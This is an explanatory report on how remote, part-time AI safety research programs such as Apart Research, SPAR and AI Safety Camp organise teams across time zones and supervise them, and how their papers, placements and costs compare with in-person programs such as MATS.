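# Remote, part-time research teams across time zones in AI safety programs

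## How remote AI safety research programs work

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several organisations run research programs for people new to the field. Some of these programs are remote, which means the teams do their ordinary work online, though they may also meet in person. A typical remote team is a handful of people in different countries who each spend about ten hours a week on one project, usually alongside a job or degree. About once a week they meet an advisor (an experienced researcher who guides their research decisions) or a research project manager (a staff member who keeps them on schedule, reads their drafts and finds expert help). They aim to produce a paper or report in three to six months.

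Part of the work is live, with everyone on a call. The rest is asynchronous, meaning that members contribute at different times through written messages, documents or recordings. *Welcome to the Apart Lab Studio!*, Apart Research's handbook for participants in one such program, describes both. Participants can book live feedback sessions with staff in a voice channel on the chat platform Discord. They also fill in a weekly progress form, which takes each person about five minutes.

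A remote team can work together live only during its overlap window, the hours when all its members can reasonably meet. This window can be very small. When Apart Research advertised for an operations coordinator, it wanted someone whose hours overlapped significantly with both UTC-6/7 and UTC+1/2, roughly the time zones of Denver and Berlin. For most of the year, 9 a.m. in Denver is 5 p.m. in Berlin, so people who keep office hours in those cities share no working time. A team spread across both has to hold calls in somebody's evening or early morning, and it does most of its other work in writing.

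### Apart Research: from a weekend hackathon to a paper

Apart Research, a nonprofit, is the main example of the format. In 2023 its weekend hackathons had only one follow-up program, then called the Apart Lab Fellowship. Apart added a stage between the two in late 2024, and the route now has three steps: Sprint, Studio and Fellowship.

Apart Research runs a Sprint, a weekend hackathon open to anyone, roughly every month. Teams work on a set problem and hand in a written report. The next Sprint is the *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), scheduled online for 11 to 13 December, where teams will try to distinguish AI agents that have gone rogue from agents that a human is steering. They can collect traces of real agents, simulate agents whose type is known, or work directly on telling the two apart. Teams submit their report as a PDF and indicate on the submission form whether they want to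 publish.

That report also serves as the application for the later stages, and nobody submits credentials or an application essay at any point. According to Apart Research's fellowship page, *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart usually invites the top 5 to 20% of Sprint projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. Together, these figures imply a rate of roughly 2 to 8% from the Sprint weekend to the Fellowship, which is approximate because the first figure counts projects and the second counts people.

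The Studio has two parts. For the first two to three weeks, the team turns its hackathon report into a polished write-up, with guidance from more experienced researchers. For about five weeks after that, it develops new directions and drafts a research proposal that could attract funding. According to the handbook, the proposal is optional and may not suit every participant's situation. The hackathon team stays together for the write-up, but its membership can change for the proposal. Apart may invite a reliable participant to join another team even if it rejects that person's own proposal.

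The Fellowship lasts 12 to 24 weeks, and the full path from Sprint to finished Fellowship typically takes four to eight months. Apart asks for at least 10 hours a week, with more around submission deadlines, and advertises a range of 10 to 30. A fellow who keeps to the minimum works 120 to 240 hours in total, the equivalent of three to six weeks full-time. That is not much time for a conference paper, which helps explain why Apart selects so heavily for what a team has already produced.

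Apart does not pay fellows a stipend by default. It provides credits for commercial AI models, cloud computing and support for conference travel, and its staff help teams apply for outside grants. Fellows are lead authors on their papers and may list Apart as their affiliation. Working professionals make up 74% of participants and students 26%, with a median of 4.3 years of professional experience. This mix is probably due in part to the terms, since people who already have a salary can more easily work ten unpaid hours a week.

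### Who supervises the teams

Apart's project managers do most of the supervision in the Fellowship, with limited input from experts. The organisation works this way because mentors are a bottleneck. A program that needs a senior researcher for every team can grow only as fast as the supply of senior researchers with spare hours. In a November 2025 appeal to donors, Apart Research added that the arrangement lets it open a program in a new area within weeks, even where few experts exist to mentor in it.

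According to Apart Research's job advert *Research Project Manager*, the manager holds a kickoff call with each new team and is then its main contact. The manager comments on experiment write-ups, drafts and code, checks weekly progress forms and deadlines, introduces the team to specialists, and helps it through academic publishing, including written replies to reviewers. The post is part-time, at 20 to 30 hours a week, and covers several projects at once. Applicants must have supported teams across time zones and must know how peer review works. A background in AI research is preferred but not required.

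A good project manager who does not know the subject can still see that a draft is muddled or that an experiment is three weeks late, but is less likely to see that the research question is a poor one or that another group answered it last year. The team depends on its own members, or on an expert whom the manager finds in time, to catch these problems.

Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships, in which a partner organisation defines the research agenda and mentors the teams directly, while Apart handles recruitment, project management and computing and helps with publication. Projects run for about 16 weeks. Some partners recruit through a dedicated hackathon, as the AI company Martian did, and others take applications for projects they have already defined. Apart Research's *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, the 2026 call for a fellowship run with Atlas Computing, describes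 small teams working under mentors on how to specify and check what AI-written code is supposed to do. The fellowship takes at least 8 hours a week and is unpaid by default, although applicants can say that they would need a stipend to take part.

Apart Research runs these programs with a small staff. It had about four full-time employees in November 2025, and its *About* page listed eight people in October 2026. One coordinated the Sprints and one led the Fellowship. Most of the others were scientists and engineers, some of them in a newer Research Division that tests AI models for harmful manipulation.

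### SPAR and AI Safety Camp

In SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, mentors propose the projects, whereas participants in the Apart Fellowship bring their own ideas. Applicants to SPAR apply to a specific project, and its mentor decides which of them to accept, if any. According to SPAR's page for prospective mentors, *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, mentors usually need at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a graduate of MATS, a selective in-person program. Mentors work 2 to 10 hours a week and mentees 5 to 20. The program lasts three months, with the option to extend, and ends in a Demo Day that AI safety organisations attend. SPAR's staff promote the projects, handle administration, require regular written reports from mentees and offer grants of up to $30,000 per project for research expenses. Because the program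 is remote, SPAR normally turns down biosecurity projects that need laboratory work.

SPAR divides the work in nearly the opposite way to Apart. It recruits supervisors by offering them help with research they already want to do, so each new mentor brings both a project and the expertise to guide it. SPAR has grown quickly on that basis. Kairos, which runs SPAR, counted 80 projects and 309 mentees in the fall 2025 round, just under four mentees per project. For the spring 2026 round, from 16 February to 16 May, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind, the think tank RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. As the deadline for that round approached, SPAR told applicants that there would probably not be another round until fall.

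AI Safety Camp, an older program, began in 2018 as an in-person event and later moved online. Each team forms around a project lead, who may be only a little more experienced than the members. For research projects, the camp accepts leads who are a year into a PhD or have finished an earlier camp or a comparable program. For the 2026 edition, prospective leads submitted proposals by late September 2025, and everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser. They then had until 19 October to improve their plans, and the organisers judged only the improved versions. Accepted leads picked their team members from the applications that followed, and the teams worked from January to April.

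AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page lists 27 public projects for the 2026 round. Each project lead has to take an active part and spend at least 10 hours a week on the camp. The camp expects the same 10 hours from every other member, plus attendance at weekly meetings. The organisers improve the project plan before the camp starts, and the lead guides the work after that.

In practice, the teams vary a great deal. In its review of the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp listed 23 people on one interpretability project (the study of what goes on inside AI models). Another project split into an American and a European subteam, and the American members mostly worked on individual projects and met once a week to discuss them. A third was led by a senior researcher, Abram Demski, who gave a weekly lecture and met each of his four students one-to-one every week, with occasional cancellations. His students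 got far more expert time than an Apart fellow can count on, although the camp's rules do not require an expert. The camp's subject matter is also broader, and some teams campaign for a halt to AI development and do no technical research.

### Why organisers choose the remote format, or the office

The first reason organisers give is access. Apart argues that a weekend hackathon lets people anywhere find out whether they are suited to the work without disrupting their careers, whereas a traditional fellowship requires them to relocate or take a career break. AI Safety Camp made a similar case when it sought funds for a 12th edition, pointing to the researchers it had hosted outside the field's two main hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and to newcomers from places such as India and from backgrounds such as law and hardware design.

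Apart told donors that it could take two to three times as many people into its hackathons for very little extra money. In the same appeal, it said that it was working at capacity and could not support all its qualified applicants. These claims can both be true, because an online weekend event costs less per person as it grows, while a team that wants weekly comments on its draft needs someone to write them. Apart's totals fit this explanation. It reported more than 5,000 Sprint participants in November 2025 and more than 8,700 by October 2026. Over the same period, its count of fellows went from 105 to a rounded "100+", which does not suggest similar growth.

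The lack of pay seems to have more to do with budget than principle. While raising money for its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp argued that stipends hold people to their commitments and free young researchers from side jobs. It hoped to pay each project lead $1,500 and each team member $1,000, but by the time it called for project leads, it had no money for stipends.

MATS and LASR Labs, two of the best-known in-person programs, pay participants a stipend to do research full-time in a shared office. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) describes a similar program, with five fully funded months at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, intended to speed up the development of both AI safety research and researchers. The main argument for an office is speed. A junior researcher who is stuck can ask the person at the next desk and be working again in ten minutes, while a remote colleague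 eight time zones away may not answer until the next morning. People who share a building also meet researchers outside their own project, some of whom may later hire them.

Full-time, paid research programs are usually in person, but they don't have to be. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* is fully remote, pays $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time research and gives each team a research manager who works with it every day. At 40 hours a week, fellows work 320 hours, more than an Apart fellow on the minimum schedule works over 24 weeks. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart's chief executive, describes a 2026 version of the Apart Fellowship in which researchers work full-time and in person for six to eight weeks while their expert mentors stay remote. Programs like these two are still unusual, so most comparisons of remote and in-person programs also compare ten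 unpaid hours a week with a funded full-time job.

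## Coordination problems for junior researchers, and what teams do about them

People who give ten unpaid hours a week to a project from different countries have trouble finding time to meet, getting quick answers and keeping everyone involved. The evidence on how they cope comes from program rules, organisers' retrospectives and participants' posts. These sources are a fair guide to which problems recur, since staff tend to write a rule after something has gone wrong, and to which remedies programs try. It is hard to tell from them whether a remedy works, because none compares teams that used it with similar teams that did not, and people who quit halfway seldom write a post about it.

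### Finding a time to meet

Take a team of three in winter, with members in San Francisco, Berlin and Singapore. Each will join a call at any time between 8:00 and 22:00 local time, which is generous. Any two of them can meet easily:

| Pair | Shared hours | Local times |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and Berlin | 5 | 8:00–13:00 in San Francisco, 17:00–22:00 in Berlin |
| San Francisco and Singapore | 6 | 16:00–22:00 in San Francisco, 8:00–14:00 the next day in Singapore |
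| Berlin and Singapore | 7 | 8:00–15:00 in Berlin, 15:00–22:00 in Singapore |

A team split between San Francisco, Berlin and Singapore has no shared hours between 8:00 and 22:00 local time. When it is 8:00 in San Francisco, it is midnight in Singapore, and the six hours those two cities share fall between 1:00 and 7:00 in Berlin.

Day jobs make this much worse. If all three members also work from 9:00 to 17:00, the members in San Francisco and Berlin share only one free hour on weekdays, from 8:00 to 9:00 in San Francisco and 17:00 to 18:00 in Berlin, and the member in Singapore shares none with either of them. Since most Apart fellows are working professionals, a team like this would probably have to meet at weekends.

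The team can still hold full calls if members take turns with the inconvenient hours. A call at 21:00 in San Francisco starts at 6:00 the next morning in Berlin and 13:00 in Singapore. One at 7:00 in San Francisco starts at 16:00 in Berlin and 23:00 in Singapore, which is inconvenient for two people but bearable once a week. Or the team can split its meetings, with the Berlin member talking to Singapore in the morning and San Francisco in the evening, and carrying decisions from one call to the other. That works as long as the Berlin member takes good notes and doesn't mind relaying information between the others.

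Programs can avoid some of this trouble before a team exists. Applicants to Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* give their time zone, their weekly hours, and the days and times when they expect to work on the application form. Apart tells them that it uses the answers to build teams with overlapping hours. The days and times are probably the most useful of these answers, because a freelancer in Singapore who likes working at night may suit a Berlin team better than a Berliner who is free only on Sunday mornings. But this works only when staff put the teams together. Teams in the main Apart Fellowship usually formed at a hackathon, so their members may live in distant time zones.

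A program can also hire staff whose working hours fit its teams. In 2026 Apart Research advertised for a research project manager who could cover the same American and European time zones as its operations coordinator. Such a manager can meet fellows in the Americas and Europe during a normal working day, but much of that day is night in Singapore.

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, a six-week course for 12 people in 2025, had participants as much as 16 hours apart. Its two organisers wanted everyone to attend the guest talks. According to *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, they asked the people in the most extreme time zones whether they preferred very early or very late sessions, then built the schedule around the answers. Some people still had to attend talks at odd hours, but at the end of the day they preferred.

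Few other first-hand accounts mention time zones. SPAR tells mentees that teams arrange their own meeting times, and perhaps most manage with a scheduling poll. SPAR mentors and AI Safety Camp leads, who choose their own team members, may also avoid combining people whose time zones are incompatible.

### Waiting for an answer

When a team has few hours for live conversation, people put their questions in writing, and a problem that would take about five minutes to sort out at neighbouring desks can take days. Suppose the fellow in Singapore works on her project in the evenings, after her job, and her advisor in San Francisco answers messages in the morning. On Monday at 19:00, when it is 3:00 in San Francisco, she writes that her classifier does no better than chance and asks why. Six hours later the advisor asks which data she trained it on. By then she is asleep, and she has work the next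 day, so she replies on Tuesday evening. She answers the advisor's next question, about how she labelled the examples, on Wednesday evening, and a third, about the error on the training data, on Thursday evening. The advisor then sees the problem, and the fellow reads the diagnosis on Friday evening.

With one round trip a day, a message that prompts *k* clarifying questions gets its answer *k* + 1 days after it was sent. An experienced researcher who hits a bug would put the data, the labels and the training error in her first message and have an answer the next day, or more likely she would check the labels herself and not need to ask. A novice doesn't yet know which details matter. She may also be unable to tell which other task is safe to start while she waits, since the bug might affect that one too. If she works ten hours a week, three clarifying questions mean a four-day wait, which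 can use up most of the week's working evenings.

Good written updates are therefore valuable to a remote team. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a supervisor's guide, describes a strong researcher as one whose Slack messages take very little time to process and whose results a supervisor can understand without much back-and-forth. Newcomers have usually had little practice at communicating this clearly, and some supervisors compensate by checking in often. In MATS's *Summer 2026* listing, one mentor offers an hour a week to go through the participant's research log, with daily Slack updates in between.

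Apart Research relies on communication rules. Each Fellowship team holds a weekly check-in with all its members, mentors and project managers. The team sets the agenda and runs the meeting, so fellows must work out beforehand what they need to know. Participants must also read and act on every post that tags them or their group. During the Studio, they must book at least one live feedback session, called Studio Hours, alone or as a team. Apart points out that the weekly progress form is quick only for people who have been documenting their work and meetings along the way. The form therefore also mildly encourages participants to keep notes, which teammates in other time zones can read when the writer is offline.

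SPAR similarly expects its mentees to meet as a team every week, see their mentor every week or two, keep in touch on a chat platform and track their tasks in a shared system. For someone working ten hours a week, two one-hour calls take up a fifth of that time. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders* warns that too many meetings in a week ruin the work of researchers who need long stretches of concentration, and recommends asynchronous writing for much of a team's communication. Part-time teams have even more reason to follow this advice, provided their members can write messages clear enough not to need several follow-up questions.

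Even with a four-day wait for an advisor, a newcomer on a remote team may get feedback sooner than they would working alone. *Do not try to write your first research publication as a...* (2026), a post by a facilitator of an online AI safety course, argues that people who work alone usually hear from others only when they show a friend a draft or try to publish. A fellow meets a mentor at least weekly and exchanges messages with teammates daily, and any of them may point out that someone has already tried the idea. The facilitator thinks such a warning can save weeks of effort.

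AI tools have begun to shorten the wait as well. The teacher at the Finnish bootcamp was online for three to four hours a day, which could not suit everyone from East Asia to the US West Coast. The organisers were glad that language models could now give participants significant help. In *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* (2026), a research coach who dislikes software engineering judged the coding agent Claude Code almost good enough to take over that work, and imagined one day doing research that way. Neither account explains how a team divides its work once agents write most of the code, and first-hand reports on this are still scarce. An agent could quite possibly have found the Singapore fellow's bug on Monday night, but she would still need her advisor to tell her whether the classifier was worth building.

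### Uneven hours and people who leave

Apart tells its participants that teams that put in more time produce stronger outputs. This is very plausible, but Apart gives no figures, and part of the effect may be that teams with exciting early results put in extra hours.

The course facilitator estimates that a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes three junior authors 15 to 20 hours a week each for about four months, plus 2 to 5 hours a week from a senior scientist. The junior authors' work totals roughly 770 to 1,020 hours. Three Apart fellows who each work the minimum of 10 hours a week would need 26 to 34 weeks to do that much, and the Fellowship lasts at most 24 weeks. If one of them leaves, the other two would need 38 to 51 weeks. These figures are one person's guesses about an ambitious kind of paper, and a workshop paper takes less work, but they help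 explain Apart's advice that members of teams with fewer than three people will probably have to work more than 10 hours a week.

Uneven effort causes trouble even if nobody leaves. Within SPAR's range of weekly hours, one team member could do four times as much as another, and the two may later disagree about who should be first author. Apart has participants sign a Lab Agreement that covers authorship, contributions and the sharing of any funding, so the subject at least comes up early. SPAR sets no official limit on how many projects a mentee can join, but if someone's accepted projects add up to more than 30 hours a week, an organiser asks them whether that is sustainable.

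SPAR's main safeguard is requiring regular reports, which are meant to keep mentees making progress. According to *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for the program, these include a mandatory midterm and final report so that each project leaves legible outputs. In a three-month program, a midterm report can expose a stalled project while there is still time to reduce its scope. However, reports also add work for mentees who are falling behind because of exams or a crisis at work.

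Obligation to teammates may motivate junior researchers more than obligation to the program. The course facilitator points out that everyone on a weekly team call commits to what they will finish by the next one, whereas a person who gets stuck working alone can easily get discouraged and give up. Somebody has to notice when the commitments are unrealistic. In *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026), a manager of six research groups at MARS, another part-time fellowship, lists workload distribution, scheduling and team morale among the skills the job teaches. The manager argues for taking such jobs but concedes that managing other people can be emotionally taxing.

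The Finnish organisers had some success reducing the load. They expected a remote program to attract people who could not study full-time, so they offered a part-time track, and about half the participants took it. The teacher met each of them individually to choose the material that would benefit them most. During the course he found several people very stressed. A short chat often calmed them, and sometimes he dropped part of the agreed work. The organisers thought this much better than letting people quit, and only 8% quit, against a limit of 33% they had set. Apart similarly asks people who cannot meet its expectations to write to the staff, who will work out a way forward with them.

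Programs intend some departures. In its 2025 appeal to donors, *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI...*, Apart Research called it a feature that many people leave after a Sprint or the Studio, since it can then concentrate its support on the most promising teams. Those people leave between stages with a finished piece of work, whereas a member who disappears in week nine of a Fellowship leaves the others with half-written code and a third less time.

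### Thin supervision and isolation

In 2022 an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of past AI Safety Camp participants and found that mentors mostly mattered less to them than the researcher had expected. Unless a mentor put in many hours, which few did, the team made its own decisions and asked the mentor for occasional advice and a proofread of the final report. Project leads have since taken over guiding the teams, so the interviews are more useful for understanding teams with nominal mentors than the camp as it runs today.

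Interviewees also tended to think they would prefer the remote format to an in-person one. This is weak evidence about what an office would have added, because they had not tried both and had all chosen to join an online program, but it suggests they were not unhappy. The camp's coordinator replied that the online format might particularly suit machine learning engineering, while conceptual research may go better with spontaneous chats and a flip chart at a retreat.

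The camp has had too few staff to supervise teams closely from the centre. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the 2024 edition had 159 participants and two staff, the most participants and the fewest staff of any edition up to then. A former participant, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, defended the model, arguing that established mentors are a bottleneck and that somebody has to find a structure that works without them. MATS could not have replaced the camp for this person.

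SPAR once required only one hour a week from advisors, who could let the students manage the project themselves, according to an older page from the program. It now asks supervisors for 2 to 10 hours a week, which is between half an hour and two and a half hours per mentee on a project with about four mentees.

MATS participants also get half an hour with a mentor by default, according to the research coach, although MATS is full-time, in person and much more selective. So remote programs are not the only ones short of mentor time. MATS adds an office full of colleagues and a coach who helps with nearly everything else, from conflicts and career plans to sleep, and who shows participants how to make the most of their 30 minutes.

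Participants who have worked in such an office value it highly. *My reflections on doing a research fellowship* (2025) describes nine weeks at Pivotal, an in-person fellowship in London. Its author calls the weekly meetings with a mentor central to the experience, and meeting the other fellows perhaps the best part of it. In regular sessions, three fellows at a time presented work in progress and the rest commented, which taught the author, a lawyer, to explain liability law to people who knew none. The author also thinks lunchtime conversation about one's work is extremely underrated and impossible to get outside such places. A remote team could copy the feedback sessions quite easily, but the lunchtime conversation would be harder to copy.

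The founder of a small research organisation reports much the same in *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things...* (2026). While working remotely, the founder got feedback only occasionally and had to plan for it, and made much less progress than in a shared London office. The comparison is loose, since the time in London also included conferences and events, and a lone founder has no teammates. Still, remote fellows may also need to plan for feedback, because nobody overhears their problem and offers a suggestion.

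The most detailed account of isolation comes from the Finnish bootcamp, although its participants were mostly studying set material and had no shared project. They worked online for five weeks, in a virtual office where they could walk up to one another's desks, and met in Finland for the sixth. Pair programming is valuable in similar courses, but here it happened only a few times, even though the organisers offered to match people up. The organisers blame the large time differences, the different speeds at which people worked, and their own failure to arrange social events at the start, when participants did not yet know each other. They had dropped the idea because more screen time after eight hours of study did not sound like fun. Regular coffee chats began about halfway through, at the participants' request, but soon fizzled out.

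The effects seem to have lasted into the week in Finland. Participants had to form project groups on the last day of the remote phase. The organisers advised them to team up, but only three pairs formed and everyone else worked alone. Some said afterwards that they would have liked company. The organisers recommend starting social events immediately and checking on every participant regularly, since someone in a distant time zone can go almost unnoticed. They say they are still unsure how to get people to learn together online.

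Other programs are trying versions of the same idea. The Future Impact Group (FIG) runs a 12-week, part-time remote fellowship, and its *Our Fellowship* page lists coworking sessions, help with problems, and opening and closing events. Apart asks Heron applicants whether they would like to work from one of its hubs, which would give fellows some company even if the rest of their team is far away.

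## What remote programs produce, compared with in-person ones

The best-known in-person programs report more papers per participant and a larger share of alumni working in AI safety than remote programs do. Remote programs cost much less and take fewer hours, so they can still produce more papers per hour or per dollar. Almost all of these figures come from the programs themselves, often from appeals to donors, and the programs count different things.

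### What remote programs report

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. These appear to be its latest full figures. That is about one paper for every five fellows, but teammates share papers, so the rate per team is higher. If teams averaged three people and none published more than one paper, 22 of the 35 teams, or about three in five, published. Some fellows had also had little time to publish. At the end of 2023, Apart Research had only 24 fellows, of whom 10 had finished, and three accepted papers. In late 2025, another five submissions were under review.

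The 30 placements are harder to interpret. They may include people who were never fellows, since one of Apart's examples is an engineer who joined METR, an organisation that tests AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. If so, fewer than 29% of fellows found a placement. But Apart thinks it has missed career changes among people who attended its hackathons at local sites. The total also does not separate jobs from places in further programs, although a 2025 list from Apart Research does. The jobs on that list are at employers such as Google DeepMind and METR, and the further programs include MATS and LASR Labs.

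SPAR's publication record is thinner. In early 2026, Kairos reported that SPAR had supported more than 800 people and produced more than 50 publications, or about one for every 16 people. But SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, a page for applicants, says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints. At the fall 2025 ratio of just under four mentees per project, 800 people would have made up about 200 projects, which is about one publication for every four projects. Perhaps the total leaves out preprints, or many recent projects were still being written up.

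Kairos (2026) found about 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants in such roles, and staff then checked each person and counted only those at employers they considered mission-aligned. This method is stricter than most programs describe. But the 80 come from all of Kairos's programs, including its support for university groups, so the figure can't give a placement rate for SPAR.

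EleutherAI, an open research group that runs much of its work through a Discord server, held its first Summer of Open AI Research in 2025 with no budget. It expected about 100 applications, received more than 500 and admitted 142 people to 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week and the other ten continued, with 99 participants (70%) still active at the end. That is good retention for a free program with little central staff, though the organisers expected it to fall the next year.

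Workshops accepted at least four papers from the program, after some participants had kept working for months. Only one, on a guardrail against hallucinations in language models, is close to AI safety. The other three are about continuing piano pieces, compressing audio, and how vision-language models handle spatial information. Most of the participants involved had not published before.

AI Safety Camp describes the output of each project but gives no total, and the projects are so varied that their outputs would be hard to add up. It reports that in the 2025 edition, a team of four submitted a workshop paper on detecting deception in language models about six weeks after starting. The interpretability project with 23 members ended with preliminary results. A count of papers would leave out the work of another team, which handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months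 and talked to thousands of people.

### How many researchers AI Safety Camp adds

In 2024 AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned an outside research company to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. Both of the company's directors were camp alumni. They gave the job to an evaluator with no connection to the camp, but they and the organisers could comment before publication.

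The evaluator looked up the publications of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and had ended long enough ago for participants to have published since. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or follow-ups to it. The evaluator then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. From this he guessed that the camp leads 5 to 10% of its participants to change career, and gave that range a 70% chance of being right.

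Survey results were much less certain. Of 249 people, 24 responded, and 4 of them called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them the way they were already going. The 4 are 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all 249 people if the camp was pivotal for nobody else. The evaluator reasonably preferred the publication records, since people with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it.

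To get a cost, he took the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants:

| Yearly budget | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The assessment's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher uses only the two middle values. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000, and at the survey's lowest rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $38,000 to $188,000. The evaluator compared his range with grants that pay someone to study AI safety for a year, which averaged $53,000, and concluded that the camp was at least competitive. He had expected nearly all participants to be heading into the field already and was surprised to find clear cases of changed careers.

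The calculation depends most on what the 8 people would have done without the camp. Somebody who applies to an AI safety program already has some interest in the field and might have found another way in. The assessment had no comparison group, such as applicants the camp turned down, so it can't show how many of the 8 would have entered the field anyway. It also couldn't measure the quality of the research they went on to do.

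One commenter argued that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as a single program. This objection applies to the survey and to some of the lists of alumni jobs, but the main estimate used only online camps. A former participant said the camp had helped him mainly through encouragement, which gave him the confidence to try research. He guessed that encouragement works 20 times better in person and that perhaps a quarter of his cohort had needed it. If encouragement is what changes people's careers, an online camp could lose a good part of its effect even if its papers were just as good.

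### What in-person programs report

While raising money for 2026, MATS reported 446 alumni and more than 120 preprints. Ryan Kidd added on its behalf that 80% of alumni from before 2025 worked on AI safety and 10% had founded organisations or teams in the field. By mid-2026, MATS was reporting more than 500 researchers and more than 200 papers, with the same two percentages.

Papers often appear long after a program ends. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), which analyzes a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, found that 75% of respondents from cohort 7.1 had published since MATS, compared with 33% from cohort 8.1, the latest cohort covered. Each group had only about 20 people. The analysis recommends treating the results as an upper bound on the program's impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

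The job figures also need some care, because a job at an AI company is not always a safety job. In a MATS survey of earlier alumni, three described their work as AI capabilities, which means making AI more powerful. Two of them worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

LASR Labs aims to produce a paper from every team of three or four. In 2023 four of its five groups had papers accepted, and in 2024 all five had papers accepted to NeurIPS workshops. LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Three LASR papers appeared at the main NeurIPS conference that year, one as an oral presentation. According to LASR Labs, 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Between June and November 2025, Apart had one main-conference paper and four workshop papers at NeurIPS. It had comparable success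 at ICLR 2025, with an oral presentation of its work on manipulative design in chatbots.

In 2023, fellows at PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, spent six weeks of the three-month fellowship together in person. The 2024 fellows spent all three months in a shared London office, and PIBBSS reported more publication-ready research and closer ties with the field. Fellows said the office was better than working from home. But the 2024 fellows were also more senior on average, which PIBBSS credits for the more complete results, and PIBBSS had also hired a program director. The office may well have helped, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

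### Papers per person, per hour and per dollar

Apart's published totals from November 2025 and those in MATS's appeal for 2026 allow a rough comparison. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480 hours, while an Apart fellow on the minimum schedule puts in 120 to 240.

| | Apart Fellowship | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per participant | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Hours per participant | 120–240 | 480 |
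| Papers per 1,000 hours | 0.9–1.7 | 0.6 |
| Program cost per participant | $5,000 | $40,800 |
| Program cost per paper | $24,000 | $152,000 |

MATS produces more papers per participant, while Apart produces more per hour and per dollar. Using MATS's mid-2026 totals raises its rate to 0.4 papers per participant, or 0.8 per 1,000 hours, and lowers its cost to about $102,000 per paper, but the rankings stay the same.

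Apart leads per hour only if its fellows work close to the minimum. If they averaged more than about 16 hours a week over 24 weeks, which is well within the advertised range, Apart's rate would fall below the 0.6 in the table. The calculation also leaves out the hackathon and the Studio, where much of the research begins. Including them would add roughly 100 hours at the same weekly pace. MATS's hours are also undercounted, because some fellows stay for an extension of several months and some of the papers come from that time. Apart counts only peer-reviewed publications, whereas the MATS figure includes preprints, so counting the same kinds of papers for both would probably improve Apart's relative position somewhat.

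The gap in cost is wider, but Apart's figure leaves out the time of people it does not pay. MATS gave fellows a $15,000 stipend in summer 2026, or about $31 an hour. At that rate, an Apart fellow's minimum hours are worth $3,750 to $7,500. Apart's $5,000 also excludes more than $5,000 in free computing from partners. With both included, a fellow costs $13,750 to $17,500 and a paper about $66,000 to $84,000. Apart is still cheaper, but by less than the original factor of six.

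MATS's higher cost also covers more than papers. Besides the stipend, MATS offered its summer fellows housing, meals, travel, a research manager and a $12,000 compute budget. The compute budget alone is more than Apart's spending and donated computing combined.

Costs per job are even less comparable. Apart's figures give $17,500 per placement and MATS's give about $51,000 per alumnus working in AI safety, but neither is a cost per additional researcher, which the assessment of AI Safety Camp tried to estimate. In the camp's own survey, 17 of 24 respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, a share similar to MATS's 80%. But the assessment estimated that only 5 to 10% of participants had changed career because of the camp. Counting everyone active in AI safety, rather than only those who changed career because of the program, can therefore change a program's apparent success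 rate by a factor of about ten, far more than working remotely plausibly could.

MATS has argued that conversion is the wrong measure of its program, because many of its fellows already have AI safety experience and join to progress faster. Apart's alumni also say its fellowship sped up their progress, and one estimated that it had saved him a year and a half to two years. Such gains could be large, but participants can only guess how their careers would have gone without the program.

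### Who gets in

MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or just over 5%. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people, or about 8 to 9%. EleutherAI admitted at most 28%. One commenter recalled that the first AI Safety Camp, in 2018, accepted about 80%, though so few people knew of the field then that applicants were largely self-selected.

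Two programs with low admission rates may not be equally selective, because different people apply to them. SPAR requires no research experience and says many successful mentees had none, while PIBBSS fellows typically have a PhD or more. A stipend and a well-known mentor also attract strong applicants who could not or would not do the same work unpaid with a less experienced supervisor. LASR's recent supervisors include researchers from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, who probably attract stronger applications and improve the papers. The remote format is only one of several differences between these programs, and it may be a small one.

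Correcting for this statistically would be hard, even with good data on applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that everything in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows in three successive cohorts. Coding test scores strongly predicted admission but not mentors' later ratings. These results cover only people MATS admitted, so they do not show that selection is useless. They suggest that two participants who look equally good on paper can differ a great deal, and matching Apart and MATS fellows on experience would leave most of that difference in place.

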